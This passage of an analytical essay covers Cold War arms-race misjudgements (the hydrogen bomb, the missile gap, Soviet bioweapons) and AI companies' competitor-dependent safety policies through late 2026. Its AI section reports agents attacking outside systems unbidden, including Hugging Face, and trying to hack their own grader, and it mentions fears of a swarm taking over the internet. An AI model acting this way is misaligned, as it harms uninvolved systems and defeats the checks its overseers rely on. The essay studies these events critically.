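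A similar surprise with nitrogen would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6, but not the much larger margin at temperatures the bomb could produce over a wide area. Nitrogen nuclei have seven times the charge of hydrogen nuclei, so they repel each other far more strongly. By the standard formula, this repulsion reduces the rate of nitrogen fusion by about 100 powers of ten, even at 100 million degrees. Multiplying the rate by 100 would restore only two of them. This is the best support for Bethe's view that ignition was impossible and not just improbable.

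The essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* argues, in reply to Ord, that Bethe, Teller and Oppenheimer did the calculations and reviewed them together, and that it would have been negligent not to check. This is a fair defence against a charge of recklessness, but it doesn't answer Ord's complaint that the reviewers all belonged to the same small group.

Suppose a case for safety rests on three arguments, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and only one has to be right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. But if there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that the same mistaken assumption undermines all three, the chance that all three are wrong is at least one in 1,000. People who work together and learned the same physics are more likely to share such an assumption.

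Ord suggests two remedies that would have preserved secrecy: a "red team" to look for the strongest arguments against proceeding, and a second group of atomic scientists to work on the problem separately. Either would have taken a few physicists' time in a project that lasted years. The theorists seem to have been right about the atmosphere, but the world's survival is weak evidence that they checked carefully enough, because if they had been wrong, nobody would have been left to record the mistake.

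## Cold War programmes: the hydrogen bomb, the missile gap and Soviet biological weapons

After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union each knew they had a rival but had to guess what it was building and how fast. In 1949 American leaders feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and Soviet physicists were working on one. In 1957 American leaders began to fear a large Soviet missile force that never appeared. In the 1970s Soviet leaders suspected the United States of keeping biological weapons that it had in fact destroyed.

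### The advice against a hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Americans had expected it to take a decade, so this time they had underestimated a rival. Some American physicists then called for a hydrogen bomb, nicknamed the Super. Adding more deuterium fuel would make its explosion as large as anyone liked.

Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, led the campaign. They argued that the Soviets were probably working on the Super already and that the United States could not risk coming second. Teller had held a similar view before the Soviets had tested a bomb. In 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, Americans could delay it by some years but not prevent it.

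The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October, and none of the eight members present supported the effort. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But they also thought a single bomb would devastate hundreds of square miles, so nobody could use it without killing vast numbers of civilians.

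Six of the eight wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They were not certain that the Soviets would have one within ten years, and they did not think an American programme would deter them from trying. The six believed that if the Soviets built and used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In the terms of the race models, they thought the prize was small because coming second would do the United States little harm.

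The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other nations to join in pledging not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because existing instruments would probably detect a test. This resembles the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where each side holds back because it would soon notice if the other side did not.

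The committee was not against competing with the Soviet Union in general. In the same report, it asked for more effort on battlefield atomic weapons and for studies of how to produce more uranium and plutonium.

The five commissioners then disagreed. Three voted against developing the Super at that time, according to their memorandum to President Truman, which Lilienthal (1949) forwarded as chairman and which is printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The other two wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about arms control and to develop the bomb if that failed. One of them, Gordon Dean, argued that a public renunciation would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Henry Smyth, who voted against development, replied in effect that waiting kept more options open, since a decision not to build the bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision to build it at full speed.

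All five commissioners accepted that the Soviets knew the basic ideas behind the hydrogen bomb and could probably develop it about as fast as the Americans could. This was a judgement about the ability of Soviet physicists, and the commissioners gave no evidence that a Soviet hydrogen bomb project existed.

### Truman's decision and what the Soviets were doing

On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the Atomic Energy Commission would continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) gives the reason as his duty to defend the country against any possible aggressor. According to an often-repeated account of that day's meeting, Truman asked only whether the Russians could do it, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that there was no choice. On the same day he ordered a review of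 American strategy. That order, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, described a Soviet fission bomb capability as "probable" but a hydrogen bomb capability as only "possible", so Truman went ahead without being certain that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb.

Instead of immediately ordering a crash programme, Truman told the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible and to settle the pace of work with the Defense Department, in a letter to Lilienthal held in the *Papers of Harry S Truman, President's Secretary's Files*. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, the acting defence secretary, Foster, later recalled that the letter also called for work on the bomb's other components and its means of delivery to begin at the same time. Like the builders at Oak Ridge, the planners were to start on later stages before anyone knew that the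 first would work. In August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that a staff shortage was severely limiting progress and that the laboratory still could not tell whether any hydrogen bomb was possible.

The Soviet Union had begun earlier, partly because of its own mistake about the American effort. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had searched German journals with Peierls in 1942, was a Soviet spy. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, his material on the Super was so elaborate that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American effort. That effort was then small and mostly theoretical. Soviet leaders set up a second team of theorists, and one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, soon invented a new design. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) dates the major, high-priority Soviet programme to after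 the atomic test of August 1949. Both accounts can be right if the theorists came first and the large programme followed.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Small theoretical effort | Second team of theorists, including Sakharov |
| August 1949 | | First atomic bomb test |
| January 1950 | Truman's announcement | |
| November 1952 | First test of a full-scale hydrogen bomb, about 10 megatons | |
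| August 1953 | | Test of Sakharov's design, about 0.4 megatons |
| November 1955 | | First test of a bomb of the more powerful American type, about 1.6 megatons |

So the fear was correct, and Truman's decision did not start the Soviet programme. Whether the United States had to hurry is harder to say. The Americans needed 33 months to get from Truman's announcement to a full-scale test. If they had waited until they detected the Soviet test of August 1953 and then worked at the same speed, a rough estimate is that they would have had their own bomb by about May 1956, six months after the Soviets tested the more powerful type. In the meantime they would have had a large atomic arsenal, including a fission bomb of about 0.5 megatons, tested in November 1952, that was more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953. The estimate assumes that the Soviets would have moved at the same speed without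 American tests to react to, and that American physicists would have found the successful design, which dates from 1951, just as quickly in a later programme.

The advisers also hoped that American restraint would set an example, but in a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, Sakharov argues that Soviet leaders would have seen any American renunciation as either a clever feint or stupidity, and would have continued their programme in both cases. Sakharov knew that programme from the inside, but he was a physicist with no part in Stalin's decisions. His argument is also weaker against the proposal by Fermi and Rabi, which combined a mutual pledge with a way of detecting violations.

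Teller and Lawrence gained from the decision. Teller got government support for a weapon he had wanted since 1942, and in 1952 Lawrence's laboratory opened a second weapons centre, at Livermore. But this doesn't show that they exaggerated the threat, because the Soviets were also working on a hydrogen bomb.

The commissioners also warned Truman that perhaps ten of these bombs might release enough radioactivity to pollute the atmosphere dangerously, and that two competing programmes would intensify the arms race. Before the Trinity test, nobody seems to have told a president that it might ignite the atmosphere. In 1950, however, Truman went ahead knowing of a possible danger to everyone, and the main argument for doing so was what a rival might do. Most of that danger lay in using the bombs in a war, but testing them also did harm, as the fallout from Castle Bravo showed in 1954.

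Belfield notes that Oppenheimer, Conant, Fermi and Bethe all opposed the hydrogen bomb but continued to take part in the programme after losing the argument. Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst who later turned against nuclear weapons, thought the only person who left over the bomb was his own father, a factory designer who kept his reason secret.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. The Soviets launched the first two satellites, Sputniks I and II, in October and November. On 7 November a committee of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the Gaither report, which warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. With such a lead, it might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground in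 a surprise attack, leaving the United States unable to retaliate.

The Soviets had won the race to test an ICBM by about 15 months. The "missile gap", however, concerned how many missiles each side would deploy over the next few years. Missile numbers should have been easier to estimate than progress on a secret invention, but the Soviet Union was so closed that American analysts had little evidence.

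According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), the intelligence agencies thought in December 1957 that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might even be a crash effort. A panel of missile experts expected at the time that the Soviets would fly at least 30 tests by the summer of 1959. They flew only 25, so the panel decided that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, though it still thought that the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962. For the February 1960 estimate, analysts based the low end of the range on the output of one missile factory and the high end on the output of two.

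By September 1961 analysts had much better information. Their new estimate, published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers. The table compares the forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts later concluded the Soviets had.

| | February 1960 estimate | Air Force view in February 1960 | September 1961 estimate | Actual |
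|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (for September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 was about right, although the Air Force still expected about 250 launchers by then.

Belfield, following Ellsberg, dates the discovery of exactly four Soviet missiles to an estimate of 7 June 1961. This date probably comes from confusing two documents. Gresham's popular history of the episode gives the June figure as 50 to 100, and the sharp reduction came in September. The number four comes from later analysis.

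The main error American analysts made was to misread a Soviet decision about deployment. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful but cumbersome, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently chose to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. The analysts saw them continue to test the first model and concluded that they meant to build a large force of it. They were guessing at Soviet intentions from Soviet capabilities, much as Compton had assumed in 1942 that German physicists were doing what his own could do. When intelligence officials began to give more weight to Soviet intentions, senators suspected them of changing the method of estimation to make the gap disappear.

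By September 1961, however, the Soviet Union had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. These missiles were a real threat to West Germany, but they could not reach the United States.

### Why the gap lasted four years, and who gained

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistaken belief in a missile gap by claiming in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. A CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact. Parties in a race usually have a reason to hide their progress, but one that wants to deter an attack or win concessions may have a reason to exaggerate it, so a rival's boasts are poor evidence that it is racing.

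Some Americans gained from the belief too. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) points out that the armed services supplied much of the intelligence on Soviet forces while competing for shares of the defence budget. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, gave the highest figures. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists forecasts for mid-1961 of 200 Soviet ICBMs from the Air Force, 150 from the CIA, and 50 from the Army and Navy. Opposition politicians used leaked estimates against Eisenhower, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. It is unclear whether Kennedy believed in it. In 1963, as president, he asked for a study of how the mistake had happened.

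Self-interest can explain why the Air Force's figure was four times the Army and Navy's, but the lack of information better explains why even the lowest figure was more than ten times too high.

Better information was much harder to get than in the German case, where a few physicists could have read the published journals. In early 1960 the CIA had the equivalent of 10 to 12 full-time analysts working on where the Soviets were deploying ICBMs, and they had not identified any launch sites. Roland Inlow, who led part of this work, thought that even tripling the number of analysts would make little difference. U-2 spy planes had photographed the test centres but not most of the possible deployment sites, and Eisenhower stopped the flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months at the height of the controversy because of the political risk. In August 1960 the first fully successful spy satellite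 brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights.

To show that there was no large force, analysts had to look almost everywhere. By September 1961 they had good coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely. Suppose the Soviets had scattered their launchers at random over those areas in groups of eight, and the photographs covered exactly half the ground. The chance of missing every group would then be:

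- about one in 34 million for a force of 200 launchers, or 25 groups;
- one in 64 for 48 launchers, close to the Air Force's figure for 1961;
- one in eight for 24 launchers, close to the top of the official range.

Incomplete photographs could therefore rule out the large missile force that had been feared long before they could rule out a small one. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, also reported in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing.

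### Ellsberg's account and the American build-up

Daniel Ellsberg spent the summer of 1958 at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. In *The Doomsday Machine*, the memoir that Belfield quotes, he describes working 70-hour weeks on how to deter a Soviet surprise attack. He and another young colleague didn't join the generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect it. The secret estimates they read predicted several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 at the latest, and possibly as early as 1959.

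In 1961 Ellsberg learned from new figures that the United States, with about forty ICBMs, was ahead of the Soviets by roughly ten to one. The Soviets could have built many more missiles in the only years when a surprise attack might have disarmed the United States, but they had not tried to. Ellsberg thought this virtually demolished the premise that they were bent on world conquest as Hitler had been. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had worked "conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem" and made the world less safe. Like Rotblat's recollections, this account comes from someone looking back decades later at a choice he regretted, but the pension story suggests that his fear was sincere.

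The belief in a missile gap changed American policy. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Bird and Bird think that the corrected estimate gave the government a new basis for planning its weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. Even so, the build-up continued, and the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

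Belfield suggests that the missile gap brought ICBMs forward by about five years. But Belfield's own timeline includes a failed American missile test on 11 June 1957, before the successful Soviet test, the Sputniks and the Gaither report. The United States was already developing ICBMs, so the missile gap can at most have led it to build more of them sooner.

The danger was a greater chance of nuclear war. If each side fears that the other could destroy its forces in a first strike, each has a reason to strike early in a crisis. Belfield also thinks the way the Americans corrected the mistake did harm. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, revealed in a speech that the United States was well ahead. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and the speech humiliated him. Belfield describes two Soviet nuclear tests, including the largest ever, on 30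 October, as the immediate response. This is doubtful, because Khrushchev had announced the largest test four days before Gilpatric spoke. The suggestion that the humiliation contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later is more plausible, but hard to test.

Soviet secrecy did much more than American secrecy to prolong the myth of the missile gap. Belfield argues that American secrecy prolonged it, since the revised September estimate was classified above top secret. Secrecy did have this effect on Ellsberg's colleagues in the late 1950s, who could not show outsiders the evidence and ask them to assess it. But the US government told the public the September estimate's main conclusion about a month later.

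### Soviet biological weapons after 1972

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and the country destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the two superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

According to Belfield, the Soviets thought that the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed that it would cheat on the treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Soviet biologists said they put performance ahead of safety partly because the Americans might catch up. The two accounts differ on which side the Soviets thought was ahead. Both are brief and second-hand, and people who broke a treaty have an obvious motive to claim they thought the other side was breaking it too.

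The fear can't be the only cause, because the Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades before the treaty. At most it explains why the programme grew after 1972 instead of ending. Belfield offers another reason, which is that by then many Soviet officials, officers and managers had a stake in the programme and could lobby for it and influence how their leaders saw the American threat. In the United States, Nixon's decision removed the group that would have lobbied for more.

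The suspicion was hard to disprove because the convention had no inspections and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Satellites could find a missile site but were little help in telling such laboratories apart. The United States also kept a programme of defensive research, which a suspicious observer could take for a cover. Even calls for a ban can feed suspicion. One reader of Belfield's essay mentions a claim that Japan started its biological weapons programme before the Second World War because Westerners were writing about the need to ban such weapons, and the Japanese assumed that the West already had them.

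In 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, which is roughly what the six advisers had wanted Truman to do with the hydrogen bomb in 1949. If the Soviet leaders did take this for a trick, they reacted as Sakharov thought they would have reacted to an American decision not to build the hydrogen bomb. But a hydrogen bomb needs a test that other countries can detect, so they can at least partly see a rival's restraint, whereas nobody could see that the American biological programme had stopped.

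In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed people living and working downwind. For more than a decade, Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues, who investigated in the city in 1992, identified at least 66 deaths, but the true number may be higher because the KGB had confiscated hospital records. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrongly date the accident to April 1982 and give the number of deaths as over 100, which is uncertain.

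Ken Alibek, a senior official of the programme who later moved to the United States, was not there, but he wrote that workers had removed a clogged air filter and the next shift had started the machines without a new one. If the story is right, it shows careless work with a deadly material. It does not show that anyone was hurrying because of the Americans, since a factory with no rival can make the same mistake. The belief about the United States may have mattered earlier, by helping to keep the laboratory running.

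Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so the outbreak ended by itself. The Soviet programme also worked on smallpox, which does spread between people. A smallpox escape could have harmed people in every country, including the Soviet Union. Unlike the American public in 1950, the people of Sverdlovsk did not know that their government had the weapon.

### Belfield's thesis and the choice of cases

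Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, draws a general warning from the atomic bomb and the missile gap. In both cases, brilliant and well-meaning people believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy and helped their government to sprint, but the enemy was not sprinting. In Belfield's view, the main effect was to bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner. Belfield concludes that experts should make sure there really is a race, be wary when officials insist on secrecy, and not give up their own influence too easily.

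The essay adds two shorter examples, the Soviet biological programme and the "bomber gap" of 1954 to 1957. In those years American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets had only 30 of the bomber model in question in 1956 and built 93 in all. According to Belfield, these could not reach the mainland United States.

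One reader, Stefan, objected that the essay rests on two cases that support its view, while contrary cases are mentioned briefly and don't affect its lessons. Belfield had noted, for example, that the United States underestimated how soon the Soviets would have an atomic bomb. Belfield conceded that the essay could not establish a pattern, since it never defined the full set of cases and chose its main ones by their outcome. Its purpose was to give readers two memorable cautionary tales, so that someone who feels pressure to join a sprint stops to check.

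That is a fair defence of the advice to check, which is sound as long as a mistake is possible and checking costs little compared with the programme. But we can't infer from it how likely a mistake is. Suppose leaders have feared a close rival 40 times. A writer could find the same two vivid mistakes whether the leaders were wrong 30 times or only five.

Sorting the cases by what people feared and what was true gives a better idea of the problem.

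| | The rival was close or working hard | The rival was far behind or not trying |
|---|---|---|
| **They feared a close rival** | Americans and the Soviet hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Allies and the German bomb; Soviets and the American hydrogen bomb, 1948; bomber gap; missile gap; Soviets and American biological weapons after 1969 |
| **They did not fear a close rival** | Germans and the American bomb, 1942–45; Americans and the Soviet atomic bomb before 1949 | Hardly any famous cases |

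The number of entries in each cell mostly reflects what people like to write about, so the fullest cell, the top right, is only weak support for Belfield. Historians and essayists look for surprising mistakes, which make better stories than a government correctly fearing a rival. The bottom right cell is nearly empty because few people write books about a race that nobody imagined, though governments must often have judged correctly that nobody was close to some new weapon.

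The hydrogen bomb is the clearest case of a feared rival that was real. Someone generalising only from the German bomb might have told Truman in 1950 that the Soviets were probably not trying to build one, and would have been wrong. However, Soviet leaders had strengthened their project in 1948 because they overestimated American progress, so their mistake helped create the rival that the Americans feared in 1949.

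The hydrogen bomb decision also counts against Belfield's view of how much influence experts have. The government's most senior scientific advisers opposed the bomb, and Truman overruled them. They might have had more effect by refusing to work on it. The commissioners had warned Truman that an all-out programme would need the support of the scientific community, and six months after the decision Los Alamos was short of staff. But Teller and other capable physicists were eager to do the work, so a refusal would probably have delayed the bomb rather than stopped it.

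Another reader, Christian, objected that the essay relied on hindsight, because nobody in 1939 or 1957 could know that the feared rival was not racing. Belfield agreed that the early decisions were defensible, but put more weight on what happened once better information arrived. The Manhattan Project continued after late 1944, and so did the American missile build-up after 1961. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, but it also depends on famous cases. It would be easy to overlook programmes that governments quietly cancelled after learning that a rival was harmless.

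Belfield suspects that overestimates are more common, because leaders are cautious or paranoid and because the people who build weapons gain when the threat looks large. To test this, researchers would need a list of new weapons chosen without regard to how each case turned out. For each weapon, they would record what each government believed about its rivals at the time, including governments that decided to do nothing, and only then look up what the rivals were doing.

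## What AI developers and governments have said and done about rivals

AI developers have partly written down in advance how a rival would affect the risks they take, which few of the people in the historical cases did. Many publish safety frameworks that describe the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company would then take. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. In the original version of its framework, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place in time.

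### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

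Anthropic also wrote that its previous policy had applied regardless of what other developers did. This slightly overstates the change, because a footnote in the policy's 2025 versions already let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could do the work of a top research team, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, a demanding RAND standard for protecting AI models from theft. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log and monitor its AI development, and publish risk reports that an outsider reviews. Like a hunter in a stag hunt, it has promised to follow the industry-wide recommendations only when it can be confident that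 other relevant developers are doing the same.

According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, Anthropic no longer has to pause if it believes it does not lead its competitors. Roussel and colleagues found a similar pattern between unequal states, where the leader pauses and the one behind races. Anthropic can't see its rivals' unreleased models, so it could wrongly conclude that it had fallen behind and lose a reason to pause.

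OpenAI added a clause about rivals in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the danger has changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines this as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
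- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, but the clause's last condition limits the danger. If two companies adopted it, the more careful one could relax its requirements only until it was slightly safer than the other, and the less careful one would have no grounds to relax at all. They therefore couldn't keep lowering their requirements in response to each other. A single reckless developer could still lead all the others to lower their requirements to just above its own.

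The condition about overall risk is harder to apply, because OpenAI would have to know what kind of danger it was dealing with. If a rival's model already helps anyone who asks to make a biological weapon, a second such model may add little danger. But if each model has an independent 5% chance of escaping human control, a second one raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 10%.

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one company takes them. It also said that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what others did.

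### Whether rivals have shortened safety tests

These clauses describe what a company might do. There is less evidence that a rival's plans have actually cut a safety test short.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's safety staff had nine days to test the model because executives wanted to launch it before the conference. If this is right, the date of a competitor's event limited how long OpenAI tested the model. But the account comes from unnamed people close to the company, and readers can't tell how long testing would have lasted otherwise.

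The Decoder mentions reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. These reports are weaker evidence about the influence of rivals, because a company may finish its reviews sooner due to competition or because it has automated more of its testing.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report is evidence that the executives accepted a risk, but not that a competitor was the reason, since managers also ignore warnings to save money or because they don't believe them.

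Anthropic's policy change is the best-documented effect of competition, because the company gave competition as a reason. However, the change is to what Anthropic promises, and it doesn't show that the company tested any particular model less.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic. In the announcement, reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

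Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

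The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

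Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the other two depend on rivals. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei also added the condition that American companies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He agreed with Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He thought the Chinese projects would run risks that American companies were carefully preventing, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily. In the terms of the race models, he believes that enmity is high and that the rival is less careful.

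In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. AI companies' share prices fell that week, which gave them another reason not to slow down.

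The chief executives' statements in support of a joint slowdown can't show whether their companies would keep to one, because a chief executive would support it in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could help a leader keep its lead. Karpf agreed that competition for customers and investors was dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself.

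President Trump replied with a burst of posts about winning the race on his social network, Truth Social. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

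The suit points to a real obstacle, because antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to hold back products, and a court could see an agreement to slow AI development in much the same way. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in *AI & Antitrust*, published in November 2026. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A government could also avoid the problem by limiting the speed of development itself, because the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

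### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of leading American AI companies met Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

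- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks other systems;
- an internal team that checks these controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no legal requirements but leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

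None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance, so Gan's model implies that the Accord won't slow the race. The Accord could still help a later agreement. Companies that want to coordinate their pace need to know whether a competitor is cheating, and outside auditors could tell them if companies allowed it. But under the Accord, auditors check safety controls and have no stated duty to tell one company how quickly another is advancing.

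Amodei called the Accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, described it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu notes that on the same day OpenAI launched several products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The delay may have relieved some pressure from shareholders, but the new money would help OpenAI compete.

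### From promises to a pause in releases

Anthropic's next steps were mostly plans. In a roadmap of 19 October, it said that rules against deploying dangerous models might also need to cover the speed of research. The company intends to propose a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). Also in October, a draft bill that Anthropic had written leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

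On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company that holds back products gives up sales to its rivals, so the pause is better evidence of restraint than an essay or a signature.

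The pause covers only releases, but the danger from self-improving AI arises inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and set a pace for the leading companies.

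Holding back releases may also make it harder for companies to slow down together, because it hides progress, which undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Rivals may wonder what Anthropic is developing while it sells nothing new. Anthropic has begun working with the embedded evaluators it promised in September, and they could ease that suspicion by publicly reporting how fast its unreleased models are improving.

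Anthropic has not yet written the pause into its formal policy. On a page updated on 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current, so the company could still resume releases under its own rules if it thought a rival was pulling ahead. Amodei hopes to formalise the steps over time.

### What the American and Chinese governments agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced regular talks with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei's second essay praises the channel.

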